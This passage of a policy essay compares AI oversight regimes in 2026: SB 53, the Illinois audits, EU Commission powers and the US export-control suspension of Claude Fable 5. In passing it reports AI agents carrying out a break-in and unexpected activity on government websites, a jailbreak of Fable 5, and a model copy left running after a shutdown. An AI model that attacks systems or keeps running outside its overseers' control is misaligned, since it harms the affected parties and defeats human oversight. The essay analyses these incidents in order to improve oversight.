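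SB 53 also doesn't cover contractors, although developers often hire them to attack models in tests or evaluate model safety. The Institute for Law & AI points out that New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects people who report dangers to public safety. Illinois added duties on internal reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

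SB 53's list of recipients does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. An employee who lost a job over contact with evaluators, as Balesni and Korbak believe they did, would probably have to rely on another law. More developers are admitting evaluators to their offices, and a simple amendment could add evaluators to the list.

### Enforcement in California so far

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. It expected enforcement to depend on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom, who said his own law "does a little, not enough".

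The first major inquiry fits that prediction. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in after it had become worldwide news, and he subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed unexpected activity by its agents on the websites of the SEC and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The company said it looked forward to providing information. Bonta spoke of holding developers legally accountable but had not accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and there appears to be no public record of a penalty under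 that law.

In November the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation, published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53. The guide defends the law as a way to collect evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. Under the law, companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* argues that early choices about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports will shape the system for years. It also concludes that California needs to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents and needs more people who can evaluate models.

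The case for gathering evidence first is reasonable, but it depends on checking that has barely begun. Since working on the guide, one writer has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI, all of which have a stake in the outcome. These moves illustrate how few experts California would have to choose from when recruiting independent checkers.

### Audits and who pays for them

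From 2028, Illinois will require any developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Cooley (2026), another law firm, notes that neither California nor New York requires this. The results go to a state agency and the attorney general, and the audit reports also have public versions.

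The developer therefore chooses the auditor and presumably pays the fee. An adverse finding does not stop a model, but it could embarrass the company and would give the attorney general specific evidence to pursue. DLA Piper thinks it is too early to say what effect the audits will have.

A compliance audit can show that a company followed its framework, but not that the framework was any good. Federal inspections of IRBs have the same weakness. An annual audit is also poorly suited to catching something like the Hugging Face break-in, which developed over about two months, though it could reveal afterwards that responders had no rule for deciding when to stop a run.

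California regulated AI auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law to register with the state from 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* lists the conditions auditors must meet. They may not have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit within the past 12 months. Their reports must include ways to fix the problems they find. Faculty might struggle to qualify as an auditor of Anthropic under these rules, because its owner, Accenture, is investing alongside Anthropic in new safeguards.

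SB 813 adds a tier of "independent verification organizations" with a credential from the state. Developers don't have to use one, but an audit can help a company defend itself if someone later sues over harm from its AI. This gives companies a reason to buy an audit, but also to look for an auditor who will find little. Auditors who depend on repeat business in turn have a reason to be lenient.

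Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, is herself concerned that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards to protect their independence. A state agency could assign auditors and collect their fees from developers, so that no auditor could lose a client by being strict. Newsom's September order asked experts to consider requiring developers to admit a "designated" verification organization to their offices, but it did not specify who would designate the organization.

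### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has enforcement powers that none of the three states has. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require safeguards. It can also require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

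Before issuing a formal order, the Commission can open a discussion with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. This could settle a dispute faster than an order would, but a developer could also use the discussion to delay the order. The Commission does not appear to have ordered anyone to withdraw a model yet.

These powers mainly concern models on the European market, and the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. The break-in happened three weeks before the Commission had these powers. With them, it could probably have examined GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would have had a weaker case for examining the research model behind most of the attack. SB 53 covers such a model more clearly, but gives California no power to stop it.

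### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government had already forced a model off the market. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Department of Commerce ordering it to deny two models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The models were Claude Fable 5, a general-use model, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed for a smaller group of customers. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone the same day.

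Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Just Security notes that the department has often used such private letters to restrict semiconductor sales to China. Using one against a model that people reach over the internet raised a new legal question. Harvard Law Review asks whether a company has "exported" anything when a foreigner sends its model a prompt and receives an answer.

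The criteria were even less clear. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. It said someone had asked Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor ones that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

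Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the order before Congress. According to S&P Global, he would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation carries out such evaluations. Outsiders cannot tell whether the officials or Anthropic judged the jailbreak correctly without seeing the evaluation.

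After two weeks, on 26 June, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "certain trusted partners" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

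Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic's commitments as the dispute ended included giving federal authorities its frontier models to test before release and working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Another developer could not use that explanation to predict whether its own model would pass.

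Supporters of government oversight can point out that officials stopped public access to a model within hours, which no advisory board or auditor in this field could have done. The suspension also led to pre-release testing and the beginnings of a shared standard, which might otherwise have taken much longer to negotiate.

Anthropic mainly objected that the same standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments", because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. If that is right, the test has a false alarm rate close to 100% and cannot distinguish a dangerous model from an ordinary one. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this argument, but other laboratories could have checked its factual claim by trying the same task on other models.

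Critics also questioned the motive. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a federal judge found that the government's measures appeared designed to punish Anthropic. That finding does not show that the June order was also a punishment, but officials already in a dispute with the company made this very hard to rule out by using a secret letter and unpublished criteria.

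The order applied to some internal use because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. However, it restricted access to models and did not require the company to stop training or testing them.

### Proposals for a power to block

Anthropic said in its June statement that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments", through a process set by statute that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Dario Amodei has since argued for a federal agency with this power. Such a law could require officials to publish the tests in advance, give reasons for a block and let the company appeal. A data monitoring committee's charter serves a similar purpose in a drug trial. The law's safeguards would slow the agency somewhat, so it would probably also need the power to impose a short emergency block before the full process was over.

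Amodei's agency would still act on deployments, but California is considering something broader. On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that would let the state set minimum safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design more powerful successors without human input. The legislature would have to turn these proposals into law.

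They also mark a change from 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the largest developers to have outside audits and a "kill switch". The bill's author, Scott Wiener, left audits out of SB 53 and predicted in February 2026 that they might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The break-ins that summer revived the idea of requiring audits sooner than he had predicted.

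The table compares the main powers now in force or enacted with the Fable 5 order.

| Question | California's SB 53 | Illinois's audits | European Commission | Fable 5 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Large models, including internal use. | Large developers' compliance, from 2028. | Mainly models on the European market. | Foreign nationals' access to two models. |
| Information | Reports and summaries that the company writes. | What the auditor finds at the company. | Documents and the model itself. | A reported jailbreak and an unpublished government evaluation. |
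| Judgement | The company assesses its own risks. | The auditor checks compliance, not whether the safeguards are adequate. | Officials and independent experts. | Officials, using criteria they did not publish. |
| Escalation | Incidents go to the state, and some staff may go to the attorney general. | Results go to a state agency and the attorney general. | The Commission can move from discussion to a formal demand. | Amazon's chief executive reportedly alerted the White House. |
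| Authority | Fines, but no power to halt. | No power to halt. | It can have a model withdrawn and fine a developer that refuses. | An immediate order. |
| Independence | State officials who rely on the company's account. | The developer hires the auditor. | A public authority. | A government already in dispute with the company. |

President Trump opposes state regulation of AI and signed an executive order against it in December 2025. Wiener called it "outrageous" to block state laws without passing a federal one. Developers can fairly complain about having to follow different rules in every state, but the three existing laws are very similar. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois will let developers meet some of its requirements by complying with designated federal rules that are at least as strict. SB 53 has a similar provision for incident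 reports.

A company ordered by the state to shut down a model could also miss a running copy, as OpenAI's staff did with the research model in July. California's recommendations would require companies to prepare shutdown procedures and have someone verify them. To be useful, the verification would have to include a drill in which the company turns off every copy of a model and an outsider looks for any still running.
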